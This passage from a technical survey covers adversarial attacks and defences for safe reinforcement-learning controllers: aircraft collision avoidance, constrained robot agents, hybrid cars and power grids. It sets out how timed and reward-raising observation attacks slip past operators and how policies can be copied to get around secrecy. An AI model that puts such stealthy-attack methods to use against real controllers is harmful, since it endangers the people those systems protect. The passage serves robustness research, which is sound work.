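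A fixed threshold was hard to choose because the safety values keep changing during training. Wang and colleagues therefore set δ to the mean of Q_safe over all the actions in the current state. Suppose, with three actions for simplicity, that the networks give these values:

| | Q_goal | Q_safe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Fly straight | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.64 |
| Turn right | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.49 |

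An ordinary DQN turns left. The mean safety value is −0.09, so SafeDQN discards the left turn and flies straight.

The highest safety value is never below the mean, so at least one action always passes and the loop always ends. But an action can pass just because the alternatives are worse. If traffic closes in and every safety value in the table falls by 0.5, the mean also falls by 0.5, so the same actions pass. The aircraft still flies straight, even though the safety value of doing so is now −0.56, which is worse than the penalty for a conflict that is certain to happen.

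Very unsafe actions also lower the threshold for the rest. If seven of the nine actions have a safety value of −1, one has −0.4 and one has 0, the threshold is the mean, about −0.82. The action at −0.4 passes, and the aircraft takes it if it leads to the target fast enough, even though a perfectly safe action is available. In empty airspace, the rule is too strict instead. The safety values differ only by small estimation errors, but the loop still discards every action below the mean, which may include the most direct one.

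Wang and colleagues describe using their threshold only to choose an action, not to compute the Bellman target as Deep Constrained Q-learning does.

### What the aircraft observes

The X in SafeDQN-X marks a version that observes only the three nearest aircraft. Its input has 20 numbers, of which 12 give the position and velocity of each neighbour and 8 give the controlled aircraft's own position, velocity, speed, heading and target position. The input size doesn't depend on the number of aircraft, so Wang and colleagues could train this version with a random number of routes. The versions without the X observe every aircraft and train with a fixed number of routes.

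Networks given information about the three nearest aircraft learned faster than networks given information about more, and Wang and colleagues argue that information about distant aircraft only hinders learning. Leaving out the other aircraft carries some risk, because the nearest are not always the most dangerous. A fast aircraft on a collision course may be the fourth nearest until shortly before it arrives.

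The safety network also produces a single value for the whole state, which Wang and colleagues propose that pilots and controllers could use to gauge danger. In one example scene, with no other aircraft close by, the value was 0.1352 and the goal network effectively determined the action. In a second, with traffic close by, the value was −0.0013. The goal network rated accelerating to the left highest, the safety network rated turning right highest, and the aircraft accelerated straight ahead.

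The readings rank the two scenes correctly, but they can't be accurate estimates of danger, because safety rewards are never positive and the true value therefore can't exceed zero. Taken literally, the second reading would also mean that the crowded scene was almost free of danger. With values like these, even a carefully chosen fixed threshold would not correspond to a known level of risk.

### Results without an attack

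Wang and colleagues tested all four designs on the same 1,000 test cases, 500 with five routes and 500 with ten. The results with ten routes were as follows.

| | Collisions | Conflicts | Ran out of time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 15.0% | 5.52% | 0.0% | 203 |
| SafeDQN | 11.8% | 1.71% | 3.8% | 325 |
| DQN-X | 11.8% | 3.69% | 0.0% | 217 |
| SafeDQN-X | 2.0% | 1.02% | 1.8% | 316 |

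SafeDQN-X collided in 10 of the 500 flights (2.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1% to 3.6%), and DQN-X collided in 59 (11.8%, with an interval of 9.3% to 14.9%). Luck in the choice of test cases can't plausibly explain the difference. With five routes, the collision rate was 0.6% for SafeDQN-X and 7.0% for DQN-X.

The safety network did much less for the versions trained on a fixed number of routes. With ten routes, collisions fell from 75 in 500 (interval 12.1% to 18.4%) to 59 in 500 (9.3% to 14.9%), a difference that could well be chance. The X changes alone also lowered an ordinary DQN's collision rate only to 11.8%, and with five routes DQN-X collided slightly more often than DQN (7.0% against 5.2%). The rate reached 2.0% only with both the safety network and the X changes. Presumably a veto helps only when the safety values behind it are reasonably accurate. It is unclear whether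 the accuracy came from the smaller input or the more varied training, since the X versions have both.

These intervals account only for uncertainty from sampling the test cases. Wang and colleagues report one set of figures for each design, and retraining a design from different starting weights could produce a better or worse controller.

The reported conflict rate is lower than the collision rate, so it can't be a share of flights, because aircraft must lose separation before they collide. It is probably a share of time steps, in which case longer flights lower it even if the number of conflicts stays the same. The rate was 72% lower with SafeDQN-X than with DQN-X, but after adjusting for flight length, conflicts per flight were about 60% lower.

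With the extra safety, flights took 46% more steps to reach the target, and a few never reached it. Wang and colleagues consider this worthwhile, which seems right when the alternative is a collision. The advantage in avoiding conflicts shrank with more than 20 routes, when the airspace was too crowded for any of the controllers to do well. The collision rate was still 2%, or one flight in fifty.

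### False observations aimed at the safety network

Wang and colleagues then attacked the trained controllers in the ten-route setting, using only observation attacks. The adversary had full access to the networks and could shift every number in the observation by up to ε. It used the fast gradient sign method against one network at a time. A safety-directed attack weakens the safety network's preference for its safest action, and a goal-directed attack does the same to the goal network.

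Safety-directed attacks at every step increased collisions and conflicts but hardly changed flight times, so an operator who monitored only delays would miss these attacks. Goal-directed attacks made flights much longer and also increased collisions and conflicts. Wang and colleagues attribute this increase to the extra time in traffic.

An adversary that interferes at every step is relatively easy to detect, so Wang and colleagues also tried one that acts only when the network under attack assigns much higher values to some actions than to others. For the safety network, this tends to happen when another aircraft is close and the choice of action matters. With ε at 0.03, safety-directed perturbations at about a quarter of the time steps raised collisions as much as constant perturbation did. Perturbing a tenth of the steps was enough to match a constant attack's effect on conflicts, flight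 time and flights that ran out of time.

The veto failed to stop this because both networks received the same false observation. The drones' shield has the same weakness. In the three-action example, suppose a false position raises the left turn's safety value from −0.20 to −0.02. The mean becomes −0.03, so the left turn passes the veto and the aircraft turns towards the traffic.

### Why the most accurate safety network was the most exposed

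As Wang and colleagues made the timed attacks more frequent, SafeDQN-X performed much worse, while DQN, DQN-X and SafeDQN changed little.

They attribute this to the attack's reliance on the controller's own Q-values. An attacker can use an accurate safety network to identify critical moments and dangerous actions. SafeDQN also has a safety network, but its results without an attack suggest that its safety values are poor, so an attacker who uses them intervenes at the wrong moments. The ordinary DQNs have no separate safety values to exploit.

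This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate accuracy as the cause. The adversary targeted the safety values of the two SafeDQN versions and the overall Q-values of the two DQN versions, so the two types of controller faced different attacks. SafeDQN-X also started with a lower natural collision rate, 2.0% against 11.8% or 15.0% for the others, so its rate could rise the most and still be no higher than theirs. Finally, the comparison included only one accurate safety network.

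A more serious problem with reading the flat results of the other three controllers as robustness is that an attacker need not use the victim's own safety values. Someone could train an accurate safety network separately, then use it to choose when to attack a controller whose own values are poor and which false readings to feed it. The study did not test this. Similarly, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) recounts that earlier defences, which aimed to keep a policy consistent under small input changes, proved insufficiently robust once researchers used stronger attacks.

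Experiments on simulated driving also suggest that attacks can succeed without a split network. *Less is More* (2024) trained an adversary to cause safety violations, rather than just lower the victim's reward, with as few interventions as possible. Against various driving agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, the adversary produced collision rates above 90%, in most cases by disturbing an average of three steps. The aircraft result is therefore very little reason to trust an ordinary DQN, even though it gives good reason to worry about SafeDQN-X.

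### Secrecy as a defence

Wang and colleagues conclude that a controller should be "transparent to explanation but encapsulated to usage". Users should be able to understand its decisions, but the internal structure that an attacker could exploit should stay hidden.

Hiding the networks takes little effort and would block the attack as tested, which needs their gradients and Q-values. But attackers can get around this by using perturbations designed for another network. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations designed for one Atari network often worked on others, and Wu and colleagues describe later work in which attacks designed for a DQN remained effective against the policy-gradient algorithms A2C and PPO.

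An attacker can also build a copy of the policy. In one study that Wu and colleagues review, Behzadan and Hsu trained an imitation of a policy on examples of its behaviour, computed perturbations on the imitation, and used them against the original. The perturbations worked more often when the imitation was trained on more examples. In another study they review, Chen and colleagues inferred from a policy's sequences of actions which algorithm had trained it, then reproduced the policy closely by observing only its outward behaviour. These experiments used small tasks such as balancing a pole and playing Pong, so copying an aircraft controller may be harder. However, when aircraft broadcast their positions, an observer can get a good record of both the surrounding traffic and the controller's response to it.

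An attacker who copies the policy does not automatically get the safety values, but could train a safety network in a similar simulator, since collisions and conflicts are easy to define. Wang and colleagues have published the source code of their prototype, which is good research practice but makes such training even easier.

Their two aims also conflict, because the danger reading is meant to show people when the situation is critical, and the timed attack needs much the same information. An attacker who can see the display would know roughly when to act, even without access to the network. Secrecy may be a reasonable extra precaution, but a controller that relies on secrecy alone has no defence once its design leaks.

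### Later work on defending such a network

The 2022 study does not train SafeDQN to resist false observations. The training algorithm contains no adversary, and the attacks begin only after training. Wu and colleagues nevertheless classify SafeDQN under adversarial training in their 2025 survey and list it as effective against observation perturbations. Their own description does not support this, because they describe an attack that perturbs the controller only at selected time steps yet does as much damage as more frequent attacks, which is evidence of weakness. They cite a 2025 journal article with a different title, so their classification could be correct only if that version added a defence that the 2022 paper lacks.

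There appears to be no published defence of the split network. Quan, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Secure Trajectory Optimization for UAV-Assisted Communication*, used a two-network Safe-DQN as a baseline for a drone flying among randomly placed intruders. Their own method, Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of actions before choosing one, had fewer collisions. They did not test either controller under attack. Tree search also starts from the observed positions of the other aircraft, so there is no reason to assume it would withstand false ones.

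Evaluating Q_safe at every state the aircraft might really be in, and using the lowest value for the veto, could strengthen the design. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) applies this kind of worst-case reasoning to an ordinary DQN. Adding attacks to the training data may not be enough. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that training on adversarial data with an ordinary Bellman target performed about as well as standard Q-learning. Neither study tested a separate safety network.

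Even a worst-case veto would need a better threshold than the mean, because some action can always pass that threshold, however dangerous the situation. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) gives a more useful guarantee, though for a different class of policies. It computes a perturbation size below which no false observation can make the true state violate the safety constraints within a given number of steps. For an aircraft, such a certificate might guarantee that position errors up to a certain size can't bring it closer to another aircraft than the minimum separation during the next minute. This constraint would at least be easy to write down for SafeDQN, whose inputs are positions and velocities, and much harder for a controller whose inputs are only pixels.

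The closest tested defence protects a different kind of controller, one that uses DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) train a drone to avoid moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies its satellite position. They start from a policy that already has some robustness and expose it to gradient-based false observations of increasing strength. At each stage, they keep the distribution of temporal-difference errors close to that of the previous stage, so that the controller does not lose what it learned under weaker attacks. Two studies from 2026 address false satellite positions among many small drones. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* does so during training, and *Runtime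 Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* uses a filter during flight.

They then tested it on attacks absent from its training. Under a fixed falsification of position, it completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with 20% to 24% for the best of the other hardened policies. They also proved that performance loss stays bounded if a new attack produces temporal-difference errors similar to those of the last training stage, although nobody can check that condition before the attack occurs. The test measured mission success rather than collision rate, and it is not direct evidence about a DQN with a veto. The unhardened policy also completed more missions than the best of the other hardened policies, so training against one kind of false observation can make a controller perform worse under another.

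## Training a constrained policy against false observations

Panda and colleagues trained their drone to finish its missions despite false positions, but it had no cost budget. A controller with a budget must also keep its cost within that budget under attack, and a defence that protects only its reward can leave it unsafe. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem on simulated robots. The constrained agents had low costs in ordinary runs, but small errors in the observations made some of them break a safety rule at most steps. Training under attack removed most of these violations but also lowered the agents' reward.

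Nearly all the results below come from PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the policy-gradient algorithm PPO. These agents choose continuous actions, such as a motor force, and none is a DQN.

### Tempting policies and the cost budget

A tempting policy earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the cost budget. In the earlier Lagrangian example, the cost budget allowed 5 steps too close to the vehicle ahead. Fast driving earned a reward of 100 with 10 such steps, and slow driving earned 60 with none. The best policy within the budget mixed the two at random and earned 80, so fast driving is a tempting policy.

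A tempting policy earns more reward than the best policy within the budget, so every tempting policy must exceed the budget. Therefore, if an attack makes the best constrained controller earn more than it does without the attack, the controller must be over its budget.

Liu and colleagues also prove that when a tempting policy exists, the best constrained policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the budget. Any policy with a lower expected cost can be improved by mixing it with the tempting policy. Before each episode, the controller tosses a weighted coin to choose between the two, with the weight set so that the average cost equals the budget. The average reward rises because the tempting policy has a higher expected reward. For example, slow driving leaves 5 steps of the budget unused, and fast driving has an expected cost 10 steps higher. Choosing fast driving with probability 5/10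 uses the whole budget and raises the average reward from 60 to 80.

The proof has some conditions:

- A tempting policy must exist. Otherwise the budget makes no difference, and an algorithm that simply maximises reward will do.
- The controller must be able to toss the coin and remember the result for the whole episode. Liu and colleagues enlarge the set of allowed policies to permit this.
- The cost is an average over episodes. A single trip may cost 0 or 10.

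Liu and colleagues add that the enlarged set is often unnecessary, because in most environments some ordinary policy has a cost exactly equal to the budget. However, that policy may not earn the highest reward. A plain DQN, which can't randomize, would have to drive slowly and leave the whole budget unused.

A policy that uses its whole cost budget exceeds it as soon as an attack adds any cost, but this doesn't explain how large the failures were. Liu and colleagues trained their agents with a cost limit of 5. In four of six tasks, the standard agent's cost was below 1.5 without an attack, and attacks raised it to between 79 and 184. The failures were this large because small errors in the observations strongly changed the agents' behaviour.

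### Attacks that maximise cost or reward

The maximum-cost adversary looks through the false observations within ε of the true state and reports the one that leads the policy to the most costly action:

ν(s) = the ŝ in B(s) with the highest expected Q_c(s, a), where the policy picks a on reading ŝ.

Q_c estimates future cost, just as an ordinary Q-value estimates future reward. The maximum-reward adversary uses the same rule, with the reward's Q-value in place of Q_c. Both adversaries evaluate the Q-value at the true state s, because the action takes effect there.

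Maximising reward, the goal of ordinary training, can also serve as an attack on a constrained policy. The best constrained policy gives up some reward to stay within its budget, and false observations can undo that restraint. For example, a car that reads every gap as longer than it is will drive faster and arrive earlier. If the attack raises the reward of the best constrained policy at all, the resulting behaviour counts as tempting and is therefore over budget. This guarantee holds only if ε is large enough for the attack to raise the reward and the victim is the best constrained policy. A poorly trained controller might earn more under attack without breaking any limit.

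An operator could easily miss such an attack. Progress and travel time are easy to monitor, but a safety violation may be a rare event, such as a collision, that no instrument detects until it happens. An alarm that might be triggered by a late vehicle probably would not be triggered by an early one. Liu and colleagues therefore call an attack stealthy if it does not reduce the reward.

They tested both attacks on a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant" robot. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for moving fast along a corridor and incurs a cost for leaving it or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a large circle but must stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. The attacks could shift each number in the observation by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Each result is an average over five training runs with 50 test episodes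 each.

In Car-Run, the standard agent's cost rose from 0.16 to 184 under either attack. An episode lasts 200 steps, so the car was speeding or outside the corridor for most of it. Its reward rose from 561 to 625, so an operator who looked only at reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual. Monitoring the constraint, for example with a speedometer, would have exposed the attack. The maximum-reward attack kept the reward at or above its natural level in four of the six tasks, but the reward fell noticeably in the other two, from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle.

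Attacks designed to reduce reward can give a false impression of safety. One older attack feeds the agent whichever false observation most changes its action probabilities. It made the Car-Run agent slower and slightly safer, with the reward falling from 561 to 501 and the cost from 0.16 to 0.04, whereas random noise raised the cost to 16.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that a loss of reward may keep the agent away from dangerous regions, where the rewards tend to be. In Drone-Circle, however, the older attack raised the standard agent's cost to 42, compared with 24 for the maximum-cost attack and 20 for the maximum-reward attack. A safety test therefore needs several kinds of attack, because their relative strength varies by task.

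### How much cost one false observation can add

For a policy whose actions change smoothly with its observations, there is a limit to the harm from a single false observation. Let L be a number such that shifting the observation by some amount changes the action probabilities by at most L times that amount. (The measure of change is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.) Let C be the highest cost of one step, and p_s the highest probability with which any action can take the system straight from state s into an unsafe state. If the adversary falsifies only the observation at s, the added expected cost is at most

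2Lε · (p_s · C + γC / (1 − γ)).

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1, γ = 0.99 and p_s = 0.1, this gives

2 · 1 · 0.05 · (0.1 + 0.99 / 0.01) = 0.1 · 99.1 ≈ 9.9.

The highest possible discounted cost is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, which a policy incurs if it violates a constraint at every step forever. One false observation can therefore add at most about a tenth of that maximum.

Liu and colleagues take the p_s term to mean that a safe policy should stay well away from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the formula barely supports it here, because lowering p_s from 0.1 to 0 reduces the bound only from 9.91 to 9.90. Almost all of the bound comes from the other term, which allows for the worst possible outcome after the wrong action.

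Another bound covers an adversary that falsifies every observation in the episode. With the same numbers, it equals the budget plus about 20,600, on a scale with a maximum of 100, so it excludes no possible outcome. The only practical lesson is that smoother policies and smaller errors are safer.

Neither bound helps much with a DQN, because its action probabilities jump between 0 and 1 where the top action switches, and no finite L describes such a jump.

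### The training loop

The defence is to give the agent false observations throughout training and to apply the budget to the cost it incurs while under attack. The goal becomes to maximise the reward under attack, subject to a cost under attack of at most d. Each round of training has the following steps:

1. The agent acts in the simulator while the adversary falsifies every observation. The system moves on from the true state, so the recorded rewards and costs are the real consequences of acting on false readings.
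2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using the false observations as input. The multiplier responds to the cost under attack, so it rises if the attack pushes the agent over its budget.
3. Two extra networks learn Q-values for reward and for cost. PPO doesn't need them, but the adversary does.
4. The algorithm raises ε a little, in equal steps, until it reaches its final value.
5. The adversary recomputes its attack against the updated policy and Q-values.

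The gradual increase in ε matters because a strong adversary at the start can keep the agent from exploring, so it learns very little. The adversary finds each false observation by following the gradient of the Q-value through the policy network for up to 200 steps, which takes about 10 milliseconds. A DQN would need a different search because picking the highest-scoring action has no useful gradient.

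In theory, training against the maximum-cost adversary is enough, because a policy that meets its budget under this adversary also meets it under any other with the same ε, none of which can cause a higher cost. This guarantee applies to a perfect maximum-cost adversary, but the one in the experiments relies on an estimated Q-value and a limited search, so it can miss the most harmful error.

### Lower costs under attack, and lower reward

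In each pair of results below, the first number is for the standard PPO-Lagrangian agent and the second is for the agent trained against the maximum-cost adversary.

| Task | Natural reward | Cost under maximum-cost attack | Cost under maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 → 506 | 184.0 → 0.0 | 184.1 → 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 → 263 | 79.0 → 3.0 | 78.8 → 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 → 615 | 65.6 → 2.2 | 120.7 → 5.3 |
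| Car-Circle | 447 → 270 | 38.6 → 1.4 | 89.2 → 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 → 310 | 24.1 → 0.9 | 20.0 → 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 → 122 | 67.4 → 1.9 | 80.6 → 9.0 |

In Car-Run, training under attack almost eliminated violations and reduced the natural reward by 10%, from the standard agent's 561 to 506. When the trained agent was attacked, its reward rose to about 550, still just below the standard agent's natural reward. The trained agent had apparently learned to drive slowly enough that even a successful attack could not push it past the speed limit.

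Such a margin reduced the agent's natural reward by 40% in Car-Circle and 56% in Drone-Circle. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on the task and on how likely an attack is, because the margin lowers reward on every trip, even when no attack occurs.

The protection can also be incomplete, as in Drone-Run. The trained drone had a cost of 3.0 under the maximum-cost attack, within the training limit of 5, but 13.5 under the maximum-reward attack. A perfect maximum-cost attack would have caused a cost of at least 13.5, so the drone stayed within the limit under that attack only because the attack was imperfect. The same thing happened in every other task except Car-Run. When the drone was instead trained against the maximum-reward adversary, the higher of its two costs fell to 6.6, still over the limit, and its natural reward fell to 226.

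Training with random noise was a poor substitute for training against an adversary. In Car-Run, the agent trained with noise had a cost of about 184 under both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks. In Drone-Run, the agent trained with noise had a cost of 0.04 under the maximum-cost attack but 33 under the maximum-reward attack, so testing with the maximum-cost attack alone would have missed the vulnerability.

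### Smoothing the policy

Another defence penalises the agent for changing its action probabilities when the observation changes slightly. Zhang and colleagues introduced this kind of smoothing for agents without a cost budget, and SA-DQN is their version for DQNs. Liu and colleagues added the penalty to PPO-Lagrangian and found that it preserved reward well but often did not preserve safety. In Car-Circle, the smoothed agent's natural reward was 436, against 447 for the standard agent, but its cost under the maximum-cost attack was 126, against 39. In Ant-Run, smoothing had little effect on reward or cost, but in Car-Run it cut the cost under attack from 184 to about 14.

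This is less surprising if the trained car was safe because it drove slowly. Smoothing is meant to keep an agent's behaviour under attack close to its normal behaviour. If the car normally drives near the speed limit, the small change that remains may be enough to push it over.

Liu and colleagues also tried smoothing with false observations from their own two adversaries, but some of these agents barely learned the task. The researchers' explanation is that the maximum-reward adversary selects states in which the agent could get a high reward, and the penalty then trains the agent to act in those states as it would in less rewarding ones.

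A later test gave smoothing a better result. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, found that an attacker needs very little knowledge of a controller to make it violate its constraints. They tested the trained agents that Liu and colleagues had released, with these average costs per episode:

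| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Under maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Under maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Smoothing | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothing with maximum-cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

In Drone-Run, the agent did worse with either kind of training under attack than with no defence. Smoothing with the maximum-cost attack reduced the cost in all three tasks, but in Drone-Run the agent's natural reward was 553, compared with 1,137 for the standard agent.

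The difference in allowed error probably explains much of the disagreement. This test used an ε of 0.10, while Liu and colleagues trained the car with 0.05 and the drone with 0.025. Training an agent to keep a margin for one size of error gives no reason to expect it to be safe against errors two or four times as large. Smoothing may degrade more gradually as errors grow, but Fan and colleagues tested only one trained agent for each combination of task and defence, and separate training runs can differ a lot. The test suggests that designers of real systems should train with a generous ε and test against even larger errors.

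### Why the method does not carry over to a DQN

Liu and colleagues expect their training loop to work with any on-policy algorithm, meaning one that learns only from data collected by its current policy. They confirmed this for one other such algorithm, FOCOPS. In Car-Circle, training FOCOPS under the maximum-reward attack reduced its cost under that attack from 49 to 0.8 and left its natural reward at about 305, so protection doesn't always reduce reward.

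The study left robust training for off-policy algorithms, which include DQNs, to future work, but it did test attacks on two off-policy agents without defences. SAC-Lagrangian, an actor-critic agent that acts partly at random, had a cost of 0.3 in Car-Run without an attack and 168 under the maximum-cost attack. Making its actions more random did not make it more robust. The cost of CVPO, which learns by a form of probabilistic inference, rose from 0.02 to 98 in Car-Circle. Off-policy agents are therefore also vulnerable, but the study offers no evidence that the same training would protect them.

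Attacking a DQN during training may not be enough to make it robust. The replay buffer holds transitions from attacks on earlier versions of the network, which may no longer be relevant to the current one. The Bellman target also assumes that the controller will take the best action in the next state, but an attacker may prevent that. Venkatesh and colleagues found that adversarial data gave ordinary Q-learning little benefit, which is consistent with this account.

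A year later, much of the same team proposed an off-policy method, SAFER, in *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). They argue that attacking an agent while it gathers data can be expensive or dangerous, so SAFER uses only data from ordinary operation. It first uses convex optimisation to find a good distribution over actions, then trains the policy network by supervised learning to follow that distribution robustly. They report fewer constraint violations during training than with on-policy methods. This makes SAFER more suitable for real hardware, but it trains a separate policy network, which a DQN doesn't have.

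### Errors that build up over time

The adversaries described so far choose each false observation afresh, so a distance reading could be 3 m too long at one step and 3 m too short at the next. A drifting sensor behaves differently, and a simple check for sudden jumps would catch such an attack. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study temporally coupled perturbations, in which the error at each step has to stay close to the error at the step before. The permitted change grows with the errors already made:

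permitted change now = previous permitted change + α · (size of the last error).

For example, suppose α is 0.1 and a distance sensor starts with no error and a permitted change of 0.5 m. If the overall bound ε allows it, the error can reach 0.5 m at the first step, 1.05 m at the second and about 1.7 m at the third.

TCRL trains PPO-Lagrangian agents with two additions. One is a network that estimates the worst-case cost. For each state, the algorithm works out which actions the policy might take if the observation were off by up to ε. The Bellman target for cost then uses the most expensive of these actions:

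c + γ · max Q_c(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions an attacker could induce in s′.

The agent has to keep this worst-case estimate within its budget, so training on cost does not require an explicit adversary. (The training loss printed in the paper has a minimum where this definition has a maximum. It is presumably a misprint, since a minimum would estimate the mildest attack.)

The other addition is a pair of constraints on the rewards the agent collects under attack. One limits how strongly each reward correlates with earlier ones, and the other limits how quickly the spread of rewards changes. Xu and colleagues intend these constraints to make the rewards hard for an attacker to predict.

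The agents were compared on four tasks, with ten training runs for each. The coupled attack is designed to raise cost and lower reward at the same time. "Adversarial" in the table means training under the maximum-cost attack, as in the work of Liu and colleagues.

| Task | Coupled attack: standard | Coupled attack: adversarial | Coupled attack: TCRL | Maximum-cost attack: adversarial | Maximum-cost attack: TCRL |
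|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

TCRL had the lowest cost in every task under the coupled attack, the kind it was built for. The improvement was large for the ball robot and very small for the car. Under the plain maximum-cost attack, which is the kind adversarial training was built for, adversarial training did better in every task.

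The paper's headline result, a reduction in cost of up to 190.77 times, comes from Car-Run, where an agent trained with random noise had a cost of 34.5 and TCRL had 0.18. The adversarially trained agent had 0.36, so TCRL's improvement over the strongest existing method was much smaller, about twofold.

The coupled attack is also probably not the worst case. Coupling only restricts the attacker, because all the attacks in this test had the same ε and an uncoupled attacker could use any sequence of errors open to a coupled one. If the coupled attack does more damage, as it did to the adversarially trained ball robot, then the maximum-cost attack can't have been at full strength. Against the standard agent in Car-Run, the coupled attack was much weaker than the maximum-cost attack, with a cost of 31 against 282. TCRL agents also earned more reward under the coupled attack than without it, for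 example 900 against 760 in Car-Run, although the attack is supposed to lower reward. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' caution in normal conditions, but the attack may simply have worked poorly on these agents.

The worst-case cost network seems to provide most of the safety. Without it, the cost under the coupled attack rose to 17.5 in Ball-Circle, 27.6 in Ball-Run and 20.5 in Car-Run. Removing the reward constraints mainly reduced reward, and in Ball-Circle and Car-Run it also reduced the cost to zero.

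### Fuel, traffic and power grids

*Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) applies the methods of Liu and colleagues to a simulated Toyota hybrid on a standard 10.93 km test drive. The controller observes the battery's charge and the car's speed and sets the engine power. The reward is the negative of the fuel used. The cost is the amount by which the charge strays outside a permitted band, which narrows at the start and end of the drive so that the battery finishes about as full as it started.

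False observations are a realistic concern even without an attacker, because a car can't measure its battery charge directly and has to estimate it from voltage, current and internal resistance. Yan and Sun acknowledge that deliberate attacks are far from present conditions, but expect them to become possible if controllers move to the cloud, because someone could then alter the data in transit.

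They trained seven versions of PPO-Lagrangian, with four training runs each. The allowed error was 0.015.

| Training method | Fuel without attack (g) | Battery cost without attack | Battery cost under maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 334 | 3.8 | 10.3 |
| Random noise | 345 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Maximum-cost attack | 342 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Maximum-reward attack | 341 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Smoothing | 324 | 30.1 | 43.8 |
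| Smoothing with maximum-cost attack | 316 | 23.8 | 35.3 |
| Smoothing with maximum-reward attack | 1,114 | 201.2 | 203.2 |

Training under the maximum-reward attack cut the battery cost under that attack by two thirds and used only about 2% more fuel. This trade-off is much better than in Car-Circle, though the attack also did less harm before this training. The attack was again hard to notice, because it reduced the standard controller's fuel use from 334 g to 330 g while the battery drifted further out of its band.

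Yan and Sun conclude that every method except smoothing with the maximum-reward attack solved the problem. That conclusion seems too favorable to the other two smoothed controllers. They used the least fuel, but largely by neglecting the constraint, since their battery costs without any attack were six to eight times the standard controller's. Results also varied widely between runs, so the differences among the four better methods are less certain than the averages suggest.

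Collisions are rare in driving, so an agent learns little about them from an adversary that interferes at random moments. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) concentrates the attacks on safety-critical moments. Because this produces few examples of attacks, it keeps ordinary and attacked experience in separate replay buffers and trains on both. It also penalises changes in the policy under false observations. The collision rate was at least 22.66% lower than with the best earlier methods in every case. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* trains an actor-critic driving agent against an adversary that learns alongside it and disturbs both the agent's observations and the behaviour of the traffic environment. Related methods for changing lanes on motorways limit how far the policy may shift under the worst false observation, so they are closer to smoothing than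 to a cost budget.

*Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Amiri, 2026) presents RADAR, which covers lane-keeping and voltage control in a power grid. Its adversary learns attacks that respect the physics of the system, and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, models how their effects accumulate. Training alternates between the adversary and a policy with a Lagrange multiplier, much as in Liu and colleagues' loop. Amiri reports over 80% fewer safety violations than strong baselines under the strongest attacks, up to 35% more reward in the worst case, and only a minor loss in normal operation. The percentage reduction in violations doesn't by itself establish that the controller is safe enough to use, since if a baseline left its lane 50 times, an 80% reduction would still leave 10 departures.

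## Choosing actions by their worst-case Q-value

Training under attack prepares a controller for false observations like those used in training, but doesn't guarantee that it will handle others well. A DQN allows a more direct defence because it has only a few actions to compare. Given a reading and a perturbation bound ε, a program can calculate how low each action's Q-value might be across all the states the system could be in. The controller can then take the action with the highest worst-case Q-value. Other designs use the same calculation during training to make it harder for a perturbation to change which action ranks highest.

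### Bounding a network's output

In the car-following example, braking scores 5 and keeping speed scores 0.25 times the gap. A small network can compute the second score from the distance reading x with two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x − 20), h₂ = max(0, 20 − x), score = 5 + 0.25 · h₁ − 0.25 · h₂.

Each neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on otherwise, which makes it a rectified linear unit (ReLU). Suppose the sensor reads 21 m and may be wrong by up to 3 m. Interval bound propagation carries that uncertainty through the network one layer at a time:

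1. The true gap x lies between 18 and 24.
2. Then x − 20 lies between −2 and 4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 4. Likewise, 20 − x lies between −4 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
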